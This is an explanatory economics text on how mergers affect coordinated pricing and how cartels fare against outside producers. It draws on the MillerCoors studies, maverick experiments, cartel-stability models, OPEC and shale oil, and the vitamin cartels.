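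*The Market Power Effects of a Merger* (Miller and Weinberg, 2016) uses supermarket scanner data from 39 regions to track the prices of 13 leading beer brands from 2001 to 2011. Inflation-adjusted beer prices fell slightly for the first seven years. In autumn 2008, the prices of Bud Light, Miller Lite and Coors Light rose by about 8% and stayed up. After accounting for economic conditions, Miller and Weinberg estimate that prices for the two big brewers' brands rose by roughly 6%, both in absolute terms and relative to imported beer.

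MillerCoors might have raised its prices simply because Miller and Coors no longer competed, and ABI might then have found it profitable to raise its own a little. Miller and Weinberg therefore estimated how much ABI's prices would have risen after the merger under ordinary competition. They focused on ABI because the merger had not lowered its costs, and they used the importers Modelo and Heineken to control for changes in cost and demand that affected all brewers.

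ABI's prices had risen more than ordinary competition could explain. Without coordination, its costs would have had to rise by 13% to produce those prices, and company documents gave no sign of that. When a brewer raises its price, some of its customers switch to its rival, whose profit rises. Competing brewers ignore that gain when they set prices, whereas a single owner of both would count all of it. After the merger, ABI and MillerCoors set prices as if each counted 26% of the other's gain. The published version of *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture* (Miller and Weinberg, 2017) estimates that this made prices 6–8% higher and markups 17–18% higher than under ordinary competition.

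The merger did produce savings. They roughly cancelled out the price increase that the loss of competition between Miller and Coors would have caused on its own, so the department was about right on the question it had examined. Customers lost because of the coordination, but Miller and Weinberg find that the merger was still a net gain for society, because the brewers' savings exceeded what customers lost.

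*Efficiencies Brewed* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2013) can be reconciled with this, although it found that greater concentration raised prices by 2% on average and that lower costs offset nearly all of the increase. It compared regions where the merger greatly increased concentration with regions where it didn't, and regions that gained more from shorter shipping distances with those that gained less, so it couldn't detect a price increase that occurred in all regions at once. Miller and Weinberg find the same regional pattern in their data, plus a 4% increase common to all regions. One would expect a common increase like this if ABI and MillerCoors were coordinating their prices nationally.

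The merger may still not have caused the coordination. A recession began at about the same time, and some theories predict that firms find it easier to keep prices up when demand is weak. Miller and Weinberg think the recession is an unlikely explanation, because prices stayed high during the recovery, but they can't rule it out. InBev's purchase of Anheuser-Busch might also have changed how that company set its prices. ABI's documents provide some evidence of intent, since they listed "yielding the highest level of followership in the short-term" among its pricing goals.

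MillerCoors is therefore good evidence that a merger can strengthen coordination, but neither Miller nor Coors was an obvious maverick. ABI's attempt to buy the rest of Modelo, the Mexican brewer of Corona, came closer to removing one, and the Justice Department challenged it in 2013. *Oligopolistic Price Leadership*, by Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, quotes the department's account, in which ABI announced its price increases first and made them easy to see so that competitors would "get in line", and MillerCoors largely followed. The complaint described Modelo as the brewer that would not follow these increases. Modelo had often held Corona's price steady while domestic beers became more expensive, which narrowed the gap and made more drinkers willing to pay extra for Corona. The department didn't claim that ABI and MillerCoors had an explicit agreement, as the Daily Herald's *Critics worry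 lack of competition could boost beer prices* notes.

Modelo sold only about a tenth of the beer, and one large brewer could raise prices and the other could follow without Modelo's consent, so it resembled a fringe firm more than a maverick. Either way, the department was concerned that each price increase sent some customers to Corona, and that ABI would have less reason to restrain its prices if it owned Corona too. The parties settled, and Modelo's American business went to Constellation, a wine and spirits company.

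ABI's original plan therefore never took effect in the United States, so its consequences have to be simulated. In a 2019 draft, Miller and his co-authors use a price-leadership model to attribute 6% of the price of beer to coordination. They predict that a merger of ABI and Modelo would have made coordination easier to sustain. In the 2021 version, they simulate two mergers and find that both raise prices, even with cost savings that would have prevented any increase under ordinary competition.

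That version also estimates that price leadership raised profits by 17% in 2006 and 2007, before MillerCoors existed, and by 22% in 2010 and 2011. On these estimates, the merger strengthened existing coordination. The 2019 draft put the profit gain at only 8.9%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the model's setup.

### Mavericks in the laboratory

A field study can't easily separate a manager's aggressive temperament from low costs or idle capacity. Engel and Ockenfels tried to do so in an experiment with students in Bonn. They suspected that some mavericks compete hard because they enjoy earning more than their rivals, even if it costs them money.

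The experimenters first gave participants 32 choices about dividing money with a stranger. For example, one option might give each person 354 units, and the other might give the participant 397 and the stranger 304. Of the 88 people the experimenters could classify, 12 were rivalistic, meaning they would give up some of their own money to be further ahead of the stranger. Another 27 were selfish and cared only about their own earnings. The remaining 49 would give up some money to help the stranger.

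A few days later the participants were divided into 31 markets of three. In each market, two incumbents chose how much to produce for ten rounds while the third participant watched. Production cost nothing, and the price was 100 minus the total output. Incumbents who shared the monopoly profit would produce 25 each and sell at 50, while those who competed in the standard way would produce about 33 each and sell at about 33. The third participant then joined for ten more rounds, which surprised the incumbents. This entrant was rivalistic in 9 markets, selfish in 11, and one of the most generous participants in the other 11.

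On average, the type of entrant made no difference. Engel and Ockenfels found a difference only when they took account of how the incumbents had behaved before. If the incumbents had colluded perfectly, each of the three firms produced 3.75 units more when a rivalistic participant entered than when a generous one did. They estimate that the price would be about 34 instead of 45. If the incumbents had already produced more than 31 units each, a rivalistic entrant did not make the market more competitive.

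This fits the theory, since a maverick can only disrupt coordination where there is some. But selfish entrants had almost the same effect as rivalistic ones, at 3.84 units. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a maverick must enjoy beating its rivals, and it may be enough that it doesn't mind. Engel and Ockenfels do find that incumbents produced less than their earlier behaviour would have predicted when facing a rivalistic entrant, but not when facing a selfish one. This effect faded after about six rounds, and the finding is based on only nine markets.

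The incumbents' behaviour before entry also mattered. If the two had settled on similar quantities, they did not significantly cut their output when a rivalistic entrant produced a lot. Engel and Ockenfels take this to mean that an established norm is harder to break. In an earlier experiment they cite, Li and Plott disrupted collusion among eight bidders by secretly making two items worth more to some of them for two rounds. A price war followed, but the bidders later colluded again.

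All this concerns the arrival of a maverick, whereas merger control concerns its removal. Engel and Ockenfels added a final stage in which the incumbents could pay the entrant to leave, and, as they had predicted, no buyouts occurred. In a second laboratory experiment, participants made more merger offers when the price was close to cost. Aggressive competitors received most of the offers but were reluctant to accept. Truth on the Market's *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020) dismisses that experiment as a useful classroom exercise that could not turn students into mavericks. Students playing for a few euros are poor stand-ins for shareholders considering a large offer, and in real industries aggressive firms do agree to sell.

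### Does the label fit any decision?

Fruits's main complaint is that an authority can always find a reason to object to a merger. If the merging firm is large, the authority can say that the merger threatens to create a monopoly. If the firm is medium-sized, it can say that the merger will help the industry coordinate, and if the firm is small, it can call the firm a maverick. Fruits adds that after 30 years nobody had modelled a maverick without first assuming that the firm was one.

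Authorities have used the label less freely than this suggests. The European Commission used it successfully in five of 274 investigations, and the presence of a maverick can also count in a merger's favour. When Euler Hermes and OeKB combined their credit-insurance businesses in Austria, with a joint share of 45–55%, the Commission cleared the deal partly because a recent entrant, Atradius, was already acting as a maverick. This rebuts the charge that there is always a reason to block a merger, but not the more serious charge that the same label can support either decision.

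Kwoka and colleagues make that criticism more strongly, although they think the concept worth keeping. Arguments about mavericks have been used both for and against mergers. In 1998 the FTC opposed two mergers of drug wholesalers on the grounds that they would end a maverick's behaviour. The Justice Department let T-Mobile buy Sprint partly because it thought the merger would preserve a maverick's behaviour. Heinz and Beech-Nut, two baby-food makers with no history as mavericks, claimed that merging would let them become one against the market leader, but they lost in court. The Justice Department's airline decisions are also hard to reconcile. It at first opposed the merger of American Airlines and US Airways partly because US Airways undercut its rivals' nonstop fares with connecting flights. A few years earlier it had let Southwest buy AirTran, another low-cost airline, without expressing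 any concern about mavericks. Kwoka and colleagues conclude that a policy which allows for every possibility is "not much of a policy at all".

A merger could have any of these effects, however, and the theory gives conditions for each. In the earlier example, three firms would undercut any shared price above 62, 68 and 75 respectively. If the third firm buys the first and runs it in the third's interest, the shared price can rise to 68. If the first keeps its costs and incentives under the new owner, the price may stay at 62. If the second and third merge and save so much that they would undercut any price above 60, they become the maverick and the price falls. An authority that predicts one of these outcomes is making a claim about costs, capacity or patience that others can check.

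The model by Kwoka and colleagues makes the conditions more exact and answers Fruits's complaint that nobody can model a maverick without assuming one. In their numerical example, a small firm stops acting independently once its capacity exceeds 0.20. If there are two small firms with a capacity of 0.12 each, both do better by acting independently, and the price is 0.48. If they merge, their combined capacity of 0.24 makes cooperation more profitable, and the price rises to 0.60. Two firms with a capacity of 0.05 each could merge and remain a maverick, leaving the price at 0.55. By this reasoning, the department should at least have asked how large Southwest would be after it bought AirTran.

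Lower costs, by contrast, make a firm more inclined to act independently. A small firm with a capacity of 0.20 slightly prefers to cooperate if its unit cost is 0.175 below the large firm's, but prefers to act independently if the gap is 0.25. A merger that cut costs enough could therefore create a maverick. Heinz and Beech-Nut claimed theirs would, but they would have needed to show that the savings outweighed the effect of their greater size.

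The criticism of the concept is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, but the criticism of how authorities use it still largely holds. They have often called a firm a maverick because of its reputation, without estimating what it would gain by undercutting its rivals before and after the merger. These estimates also depend on the rest of the market. If the small firm faces two large competitors instead of one, and they compete with each other, it starts to prefer cooperation at a capacity of only 0.08. An authority would have to know how hard AT&T and Verizon competed with each other before it could say how large T-Mobile could grow without coming to prefer cooperation.

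## What happens to a cartel when some producers stay outside it?

Illegal cartels usually compete against at least a few firms that never joined, as von Auer and Pham note in *Imperfect Collusion On Surveilled Markets With Free Entry* (2023). These outsiders sell more when the cartel sets a higher price, much as a small Texan oil company profits when OPEC limits production.

### The demand that is left

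In the standard model, the outsiders are a competitive fringe. Each of them increases output until its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises to the cartel's price. The cartel can therefore predict how much the fringe will sell at any price. It subtracts that amount from the total demand at each price to find its residual demand, then sets its price as a monopolist would in this smaller market.

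Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and the cartel can make any number of units for 20 each. The fringe supplies kp units, where k measures its size. With k = 0.25, for example, it sells 10 units at a price of 40 and 15 at a price of 60. The cartel sells the rest and earns

(p − 20)(100 − (1 + k)p), which is highest at **p = 10 + 50/(1 + k)**

| k | Price | Cartel's sales | Fringe's sales | Cartel's profit | Fringe's profit |
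|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 1,125 | 312.5 |
| 1 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 450 | 612.5 |

A fringe that sells only 12.5 units costs the cartel 475, or nearly 30% of its profit. If the cartel kept its price at 60, the fringe would sell 15 units and the cartel only 25, for a profit of 1,000. The cartel earns more at 50, where it sells another 12.5 units. Ten of these go to customers who would not have bought at 60, and the other 2.5 go to customers who would have bought from the fringe.

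With k = 4, the fringe would supply all 80 units that customers want at a price of 20. Then the cartel could not raise the price above its own cost, however well its members kept to their agreement.

### Market share and market power

A cartel with three quarters of the market may have a great deal of power over the price or rather little. The economists William Landes and Richard Posner popularised a formula for this, which Weisman (2011), in *Effective Market Shares and Antitrust*, traces to earlier work by Saving:

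**margin = share / (demand elasticity + fringe share × fringe supply elasticity)**

The margin is the price minus the cartel's marginal cost. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and the fringe supply elasticity is the percentage by which the fringe raises its output in response to the same rise.

The case with k = 0.25 shows where the formula comes from. If the cartel raised its price by 1%, from 50 to 50.50, customers would buy 0.5 fewer units and the fringe would sell 0.125 more. The cartel would lose 0.625 of its 37.5 units, or 1.67%. A monopolist's most profitable margin is 1 divided by the percentage of sales it would lose from a 1% price increase, and 1/1.67 is 0.6. Both elasticities are 1 at this price, so the formula gives the same result: 0.75 / (1 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.6. This matches the cartel's actual margin, since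 it charges 50 for a unit that costs it 20.

If the fringe could expand more easily, with a supply elasticity of 5, a cartel with the same 75% share would have a margin of only 0.33. Mayo and his co-authors applied this reasoning to AT&T's long-distance telephone business in the United States after the break-up of its monopoly. They combined market shares with estimates of how customers and smaller rivals would respond to a higher price, and concluded that AT&T lacked significant market power.

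The formula doesn't predict the price by itself, because the share and both elasticities may change with the price. A cartel may have a small share because it has charged too much for years. An authority that looked only at the share would conclude that the cartel had never been able to raise the price.

### The price umbrella

Without a cartel, competition would bring the price in the example down to 20. A fringe with k = 0.25 would then sell 5 units and make a profit of 50. At the cartel's price of 50, its profit rises to 312.5. Economists call this high price a price umbrella because it also shelters producers who do nothing to maintain it. The high price is expensive for customers and also wasteful, because the fringe's last unit costs 50 to make and the cartel could have made it for 20.

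The fringe and the cartel have different costs in this example, so comparing their profits is little help in deciding whether a firm should join. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) removes that difference by giving every firm the same costs, which rise with output. An outsider then always earns more than a member. It could produce as much as a member and earn the same profit at the same price, but at that quantity another unit still costs less than the price, so the outsider produces more and earns more.

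They also show that each member's profit rises as the cartel grows. Members therefore always want more firms to join, but every firm would rather let others restrict their output. The economist George Stigler made a similar point about mergers in 1950, writing that a merger's promoter gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

### Why a member might stay

Stigler later argued that this temptation would make collusion unstable in most industries with few firms. But D'Aspremont and his co-authors showed that a member that leaves earns less than the outsiders earn now, because the cartel it leaves behind is smaller and sets a lower price. If the price falls far enough, leaving doesn't raise the member's profit.

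Let πᵢₙ(m) be the profit of one member, and πₒᵤₜ(m) the profit of one outsider, when the cartel has m members. The cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member gains by leaving: **πₒᵤₜ(m − 1) ≤ πᵢₙ(m)**
- No outsider gains by joining: **πᵢₙ(m + 1) ≤ πₒᵤₜ(m)**

With a finite number of equal firms, there is always at least one size of cartel that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The proof builds a cartel one firm at a time. It starts with a single firm that sets the price for the demand the others leave it. This firm earns more than it would under competition, since it could always have charged the competitive price. If no outsider wants to join it, this cartel of one is stable. If an outsider does gain by joining, neither firm will want to leave, because leaving would reverse a profitable move. The same holds for each later firm. The process ends when no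 outsider wants to join or when none is left, and the cartel is then stable.

d'Aspremont and colleagues give an example in which n firms face a demand of n(1 − p) and each has a cost of q²/2 for q units. The table works it out for five firms. A profit of 100 stands for what each firm would earn if there were no cartel.

| Members | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100.0 |
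| 1 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 3 | 109.9 | 120.8 |
| 4 | 119.0 | 141.7 |
| 5 | 133.3 | – |

The cartel is stable only with three members. At that size, a member's profit would fall from 109.9 to 108.5 if it left, and an outsider's would fall from 120.8 to 119.0 if it joined. An outsider would gain by joining a cartel of two, and a member would gain by leaving a cartel of four or five.

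All five firms would be better off in a cartel of five than in a cartel of three, but they can't form the larger cartel by these steps. In this example, the price rises by the same percentage as a member's profit, so a cartel of three raises it 10% above the competitive level, while a cartel of five would raise it 33%. With a cartel of three, each member sells 23% less than it would under competition, and each of the two outsiders sells 10% more.

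With four or more firms, the stable cartel size is always three. In an industry of 20 firms, a cartel of three would raise the price by only about 0.6%, barely enough to justify organizing it. The cartel stays this small because one firm's departure affects the price less in a larger industry. With infinitely many tiny firms, a departure would not affect the price at all, and no cartel would be stable. The 1983 paper left open whether, under other assumptions about demand and costs, the stable cartel shrinks to a negligible part of every large industry.

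These conditions apply to firms that decide openly whether to belong to a cartel, and they assume that members keep to their quotas. In the repeated game, the question is whether a member would secretly break its quota. A cartel can be stable in either sense without being stable in the other.

### Firms that look further ahead

In this model, a firm considering leaving the cartel foresees that the remaining members will lower the price, but it doesn't foresee that some of them may leave too. Diamantoudi (2005), in *Stable cartels revisited*, objects that the firm is comparing its present profit with one it may never receive, because the smaller cartel may not last.

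In the five-firm example, each member of the full cartel earns 133.3 and could earn 141.7 by leaving. But one of the remaining four would then leave too, because a member of a cartel of four earns 119.0 and an outsider to a cartel of three earns 120.8. The cartel would settle at three members, and the firm that left first would also earn only 120.8. A firm that foresees this stays, so the full cartel holds. No threat of punishment is needed, because the second firm would leave to raise its own profit.

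Diamantoudi proved that there is always exactly one set of cartels that are stable in this sense, but the set can include cartels of several sizes. *Constructive Proof of Existence and Characterization of the Farsighted Stable Set* (Nakanishi and Kamijo, 2008) gives a procedure for listing these sizes. For the five firms, they are three and five. In the paper's example, with 20 firms and a different demand, they are 3, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 18. A member of the 18-firm cartel stays because if it left, others would leave too until only 14 members remained, and it would then earn less as an outsider than it does as a member.

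Foresight therefore makes large cartels possible where the 1983 conditions allow only a cartel of three. It also makes the theory much less precise, because the theory doesn't determine whether the firms will form the cartel of three or the cartel of 18. By Nakanishi and Kamijo's formulas, the first raises the price by 2% and the second nearly quadruples it. The argument also requires each firm to work out a chain of departures and be confident that its rivals have worked out the same one.

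### Outsiders large enough to affect the price

A small oil driller can reasonably ignore its own effect on the world price, but an outsider with a tenth of the market probably can't. If it sells more, the price falls on everything it sells, so it has a reason of its own to hold back. Shaffer's *Stable cartels with a Cournot fringe* replaces the price-taking fringe with outsiders of this kind. They are named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who studied firms that consider their effect on the price when choosing how much to produce. In the model, the cartel chooses its output first and the outsiders respond.

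This reverses part of the earlier result, because a member now earns more than an outsider if the cartel contains fewer than about half the firms. The stable cartel contains just over half of them, so with ten firms it has six members.

Suppose ten firms each have a unit cost of 20 and customers buy 100 − p units at price p. In the stable cartel, each member earns 53.3 and each outsider earns 64. A member that left would earn 44.4, and an outsider that joined would earn 57.1, so no firm gains by switching.

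This cartel barely affects customers, even though it includes six of the ten firms. It raises the price from 27.3 to 28, whereas a monopolist would charge 60. The cartel uses its first move mainly to take sales from the outsiders, who produce less because it has already chosen a large output. A cartel of only five would sell more than five independent firms, and the price would fall to 26.7. Customers would gain from that cartel and the outsiders would lose, so a cartel's size is a poor guide to the harm it does.

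Posada (2001), in *Leadership Cartels in Industries with Differentiated Products*, finds the same pattern when firms choose quantities of differentiated products. Outsiders benefit from a large cartel but are worse off with a small one than with none. The stable cartel includes three firms if the products differ a lot, and 40–60% of the industry if they are nearly identical. If firms choose prices instead, cartels of three are again stable, and an industry-wide cartel can also be stable when the products are close substitutes.

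These results depend on the cartel being able to commit before the outsiders choose. According to *Does cartel leadership facilitate collusion?*, if firms choose quantities only once, no stable cartel exists unless the cartel moves first. It isn't obvious why a group of firms would be able to do so. A cartel of large producers that publishes its quotas might, because outsiders can see them. A secret cartel would find it harder, because outsiders would not know there was a cartel to respond to.

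### When the outsider has the lowest costs

In the earlier example of two firms with unit costs of 20 and 40, the low-cost firm demanded most of the market in return for cooperating. The other firms in an industry may decide to coordinate without such a firm. *Cooperation in the Presence of an Advantaged Outsider* (Cheikbossian and Mahenc, 2012) examines whether they can.

Five firms have a unit cost of 20, an outsider produces at no cost, and demand is again 100 − p. If all six compete by choosing quantities, the price is 28.6, each of the five earns 73 and the outsider earns 816. If the five collude, they cut their combined output from 42.9 to 20. The outsider raises its output from 28.6 to 40, which offsets about half of the cut, and the price rises to 40. Each colluding firm now earns 80, a gain of 9%, while the outsider's profit nearly doubles to 1,600. If there were only four such firms,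 they would gain nothing by colluding, and if there were two or three, they would lose.

The five also have to deter each other from cheating. In the model, they do this by flooding the market for one period after any deviation and then returning to their agreement. This works if their discount factor, the weight they give to next period's profit, is at least 0.44 when their costs exceed the outsider's by less than about 6, or at least 0.54 when the gap is larger.

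Cheikbossian and Mahenc find that collusion is harder to sustain when the colluding firms have higher costs than the outsider. High-cost firms gain less by cheating, but they also lose more in a price war, so they would be unwilling to carry out a severe one. The milder punishments that remain credible deter less, and this outweighs the smaller temptation to cheat. Once there are nine or more colluding firms, they need a discount factor of at least 0.64 to sustain collusion, whatever the outsider's costs.

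A low-cost outsider weakens the others' restraint in two ways. It takes most of the benefit, so the others have little reason to hold back, and if there are few of them, it also makes their agreement harder to enforce. The model may understate the second problem because its outsider only responds to current output and never expands or tries to break up the agreement.

### Can outsiders make collusion easier?

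The European Commission has treated a fringe as an obstacle to collusion. It accepted a fringe's presence as a defence in the merger case CVC/Danone and counted the lack of one as a reason for concern in Airtours/First Choice. Capuano (2005), in *Abuse of Competitive Fringe*, argues that this confuses how much firms gain from colluding with how much each would gain by cheating, both of which a fringe reduces.

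If the colluding firms have constant unit costs, the two effects cancel out, because the size of the profit they share doesn't affect how patient they must be. Suppose two firms share the cartel's profit in the first example of this section. A fringe with k = 1 reduces each firm's profit from 800 to 225, and the profit from cheating falls from almost 1,600 to almost 450. The firms therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5 with or without the fringe.

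The result changes if each additional unit costs more to produce than the last. In Capuano's model, two leading firms collude while identical small firms take the price as given. In the table, demand at price p is 100 − p, and each firm's cost of producing q units is q²/2, so its tenth unit adds about 10 to its cost and its twentieth about 20.

| Outsiders | Collusive price | Profit of each leading firm | One-period gain from cheating | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion |
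|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 417 | 139 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 238 | 34 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 156 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that undercuts its partner has to serve the partner's customers as well as its own. Without outsiders, its output rises from 20 units to 40. The extra units cost an average of 30 each to make and sell for almost 60, so cheating is very profitable. With three outsiders, its output rises from 12.5 units to 25, and the extra units cost an average of 18.75 each, which equals the price. The firm then gains nothing by cheating, so the two partners can collude however impatient they are.

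This conclusion depends on the assumption that a firm that cuts its price must serve every customer. A firm that could turn customers away would stop at 18.75 units, where its marginal cost reaches the price, and would earn 176 instead of 156. Cheating would be profitable again, and the leading firms would need some patience to resist it. The assumption fits a business that has promised to fill all orders at a published price better than it fits a producer of oil or copper.

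Capuano is right that outsiders need not make firms more likely to cheat, and they can even make a cartel more secure. But they can also leave firms with little reason to form one. Without outsiders, collusion raises each firm's profit from 938 to 1,000, which might be worth some risk. With three outsiders, it raises the profit of each of the two leading firms only from 153 to 156, and even a small risk of a fine would outweigh that gain.

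A fringe that is about to grow is more dangerous to a cartel than one that has already grown. An existing fringe reduces both today's gain from cheating and tomorrow's profit from restraint, while an expected expansion, like the threat of entry, reduces only tomorrow's profit. Suppose the two firms with constant unit costs have no outsiders today but expect a fringe with k = 1 from the next period on. Either firm can still make almost 1,600 today by cheating, instead of 800, but will earn only 225 a period from restraint afterwards. The discount factor they need to collude rises from 0.5 to 0.78. With an expected fringe of k = 0.25, it would rise to 0.59. Firms with a discount factor of 0.7 could therefore collude before they expected the larger fringe and again once it was established, but not just before it arrived.

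The price umbrella gives outsiders both a reason to expand and the money to do it. In 1957 the economist Dean Worcester argued that entry would erode a dominant firm's share for this reason. The models of stable cartels leave this growth out because they hold the number of firms and their costs fixed. Markets for exhaustible resources can be an exception. D'Aspremont and colleagues describe models in which outsiders with the same reserves as the cartel's members produce faster and run out first. The cartel then has the market to itself, provided its members have held back production for that long.

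## How have real cartels fared against outsiders?

In the industries economists have studied most closely, outsiders have ended more cartels than cheating has. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) concluded this in *What Determines Cartel Success?* after comparing many earlier studies, some covering hundreds of cartels and others a single industry.

### Why cartels end

In the larger samples, the average life of a cartel ranges from 3.7 to 10 years, but many cartels collapse within a year and others last for decades. Levenstein and Suslow also examined 50 cartels in 19 industries with detailed histories. The median cartel there lasted six years, while De Beers's diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down. Producers of aluminium phosphide, by contrast, began fixing prices in January 1990 and had given up by November because one major producer refused to go along with the price increase.

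Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow had each recorded why the international cartels in their samples broke down. The table compares their figures with those from the 19 industries. Wars, prosecutions and other external events explain most of the remaining cases. Griffin sometimes gave more than one cause for the same cartel.

| Sample | Cartels | Ended by outsiders or substitutes | Ended by cheating or disagreement |
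|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 26% | 44% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 41% | 59% |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% |
| Suslow | 71 | 16% | 24% |
| 19 industry histories | 50 | just over a third | about a third |

The last column combines cheating with disagreement among members. In the industry histories, cheating ended only three of the 50 cartels, while about a quarter failed because the members could not agree on how to share the market or adapt to new conditions. Stigler had expected secret cheating to be the main threat.

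The figure for outsiders in the industry histories is probably too low. When a cartel invited a new producer to join but couldn't agree with it on a quota, Levenstein and Suslow counted this as a bargaining problem, even though the newcomer had caused it. Other causes overlap too. When war stopped German bromine producers from exporting, they could no longer punish the American company Dow, so it began selling in territories it had agreed to leave to them.

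Outsiders become more dangerous as a cartel ages. Its members may learn to settle their disputes, but outsiders have had longer to respond to the high price. Prosecution was a lesser danger for cartels in earlier periods, when many were legal. Prosecution ended 18% of the cartels in Suslow's sample from 1920 to 1939, and a little over 10% of those in the industry histories. *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, a later study of international cartels, found that the risk of a cartel ending rose significantly after 1995, when authorities stepped up enforcement.

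That study also found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, while those with a plan for compensating members were less likely to. In the citric acid cartel, for example, a company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy from a member that had fallen short the next year. The evidence on patience is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow found in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* that American cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, as the basic theory predicts. Among the international cartels, market interest rates made no significant difference, but changes in the firms' own discount rates did.

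All these figures come from discovered cartels. A secret cartel that outsiders ruined within months may have left no evidence, and one that never had trouble with outsiders may still be running undetected. Average lifespans also vary with the sample. Levenstein and Suslow's survey gives about five years for international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, whereas Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* cites eight years for a later sample. Legal cartels had less to hide, and Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* notes that most of them ended from natural causes, such as war or quarrels over market shares. But legal cartels could also recruit outsiders or fight them openly, so their record may be a poor guide to how secret cartels cope with outsiders.

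### OPEC and American shale oil

OPEC is the best-known case of a cartel losing market share to outsiders, though Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their survey because its member governments want political influence and economic stability as well as profit.

Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged about $110 a barrel from 2011 to 2013. At that price, American companies could profitably extract oil from shale by drilling sideways through the rock and fracturing it with high-pressure water. American crude production rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to nearly 9 million in 2014, about 11% of the world's total. Shale oil costs far more to produce than Saudi oil, but a new shale well can start producing within months, whereas a large conventional field takes years. OPEC controlled neither the rock nor the drilling equipment, and refiners would buy from anyone.

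By November 2014 the oil price had fallen below $80 a barrel. Saudi Arabia, which had often cut its own output to support the price, declined to do so again, and OPEC left its production target unchanged. It is debatable how much Saudi Arabia was trying to drive out shale producers and how much it was just refusing to give up sales to them. Brent fell below $30 in January 2016, and American output dropped by about a million barrels a day from its peak. Many shale companies went bankrupt, but their wells and drilling rights passed to new owners, and the survivors learned to drill more cheaply. The low price hurt OPEC's own members at least as much as it hurt the shale companies.

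At the end of 2016, OPEC changed course and agreed with Russia and ten other non-member countries to cut production, forming a group that became known as OPEC+. The American producers stayed out. There were thousands of them, and antitrust law would have prevented them from agreeing to join. As the price recovered, they expanded again, and in 2019 American output averaged more than 12 million barrels a day.

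Members of the larger group also disagreed in March 2020, when Russia refused to cut output further as the pandemic reduced demand. Saudi Arabia responded by raising output and offering discounts. A month later, as the price collapsed, OPEC+ agreed to the largest cut in its history, 9.7 million barrels a day. The Texas regulator considered ordering the state's producers to cut output by a fifth, which would have made some of the outsiders join the cuts, but dropped the idea in May.

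American output later reached new records, averaging about 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, or about a sixth of the world's crude. By then, producers needed about $65 a barrel to drill a new well profitably. Eight OPEC+ members began restoring output in 2025 that they had held back for more than a year, and Brent ended the year at about $60. OPEC had slowed shale by letting the price fall, but only for as long as its members could bear the low price.

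### Vitamin C and the Chinese producers

The vitamin C cartel lasted less than five years. Roche, Takeda, BASF and the German company Merck began colluding in January 1991. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2017) puts their combined market share at 89% in the early 1990s.

In the mid-1980s, researchers at Chinese public laboratories discovered and patented a two-stage fermentation process for making vitamin C. It cost less than the established process and worked on a smaller scale, so many firms could use it. China exported little vitamin C until 1992, when a shortage in the former Soviet bloc led the government to encourage state-owned companies to expand and private firms to enter. By 1995 there were about 20 producers, and exports had multiplied within a few years. The vitamin C cartel had no control over the technology, and its customers chose bulk vitamins by price.

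The members of the vitamin C cartel don't seem to have had a plan for rising Chinese exports. They set each year's quotas assuming that Chinese exports would stay at the previous year's level, but exports kept exceeding it. Eventually the three European members told Takeda to cut back its sales or they would withdraw from the agreement. The cartel ended in August 1995. According to the European Commission, the price then more than halved, and sales in the European Community fell from 250 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) in 1995 to 120 million in 1998.

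Igami and Sugaya tested whether the theory of collusion could explain the timing of the vitamin C cartel's collapse. They estimated what each firm would earn by keeping to the agreement and by breaking it, assuming that the others would take three months to find out and would then compete permanently. Roche's incentive to continue shrank significantly at about the time the cartel collapsed. In the cartels for vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene, which lasted until the authorities intervened, every firm still had reason to continue.

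Slow growth in demand contributed to the cartel's collapse at least as much as the Chinese producers did, according to Igami and Sugaya. They simulated what would have happened if Chinese exports had stopped growing in the mid-1990s, or if demand had grown faster. They also estimate that the cartel could have survived until at least 1999 if BASF had bought Takeda's vitamin business in 1990 rather than in 2001, mainly because Roche would have had a larger quota with fewer members in the cartel. A cartel's ability to withstand outsiders therefore depends partly on how many members share the sales that outsiders don't take.

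The Chinese producers then took over much of the market by cutting prices, as The Christian Science Monitor's *China's grip on key food additive* describes. The price fell as low as $2 a kilo before they began colluding with one another. American buyers sued them and, after eight years, won a verdict in 2013, which NutraIngredients-USA covered in *Will vitamin C price fixing victory constrain future Chinese cartel behavior?* (2013). An appeals court eventually ordered the case dismissed out of deference to Chinese law, not because it found that the companies had competed.

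### A large fringe beside a lasting cartel

The vitamin B12 cartel faced far more outsiders, but it lasted from 1990 until the investigations of 1998 and 1999. Its two members, Rhône-Poulenc and Hoechst, together held 69% of the market. The market shares in the table come from Igami and Sugaya, and the dates come from the European Commission's decision, except those for B12, which also come from Igami and Sugaya.

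| Vitamin | Outsiders' share, early 1990s | End of the cartel | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| B12 | 31% | 1998–99 | Investigation |
| B1 | 23% | June 1994 | Collapse |
| B6 | 19% | June 1994 | Collapse |
| B5 | 14% | February 1999 | Investigation |
| B2 | 13% | September 1995 | Collapse |
| C | 11% | August 1995 | Collapse |
| Folic acid (B9) | 3% | June 1994 | Collapse |
| A | 1% | February 1999 | Investigation |

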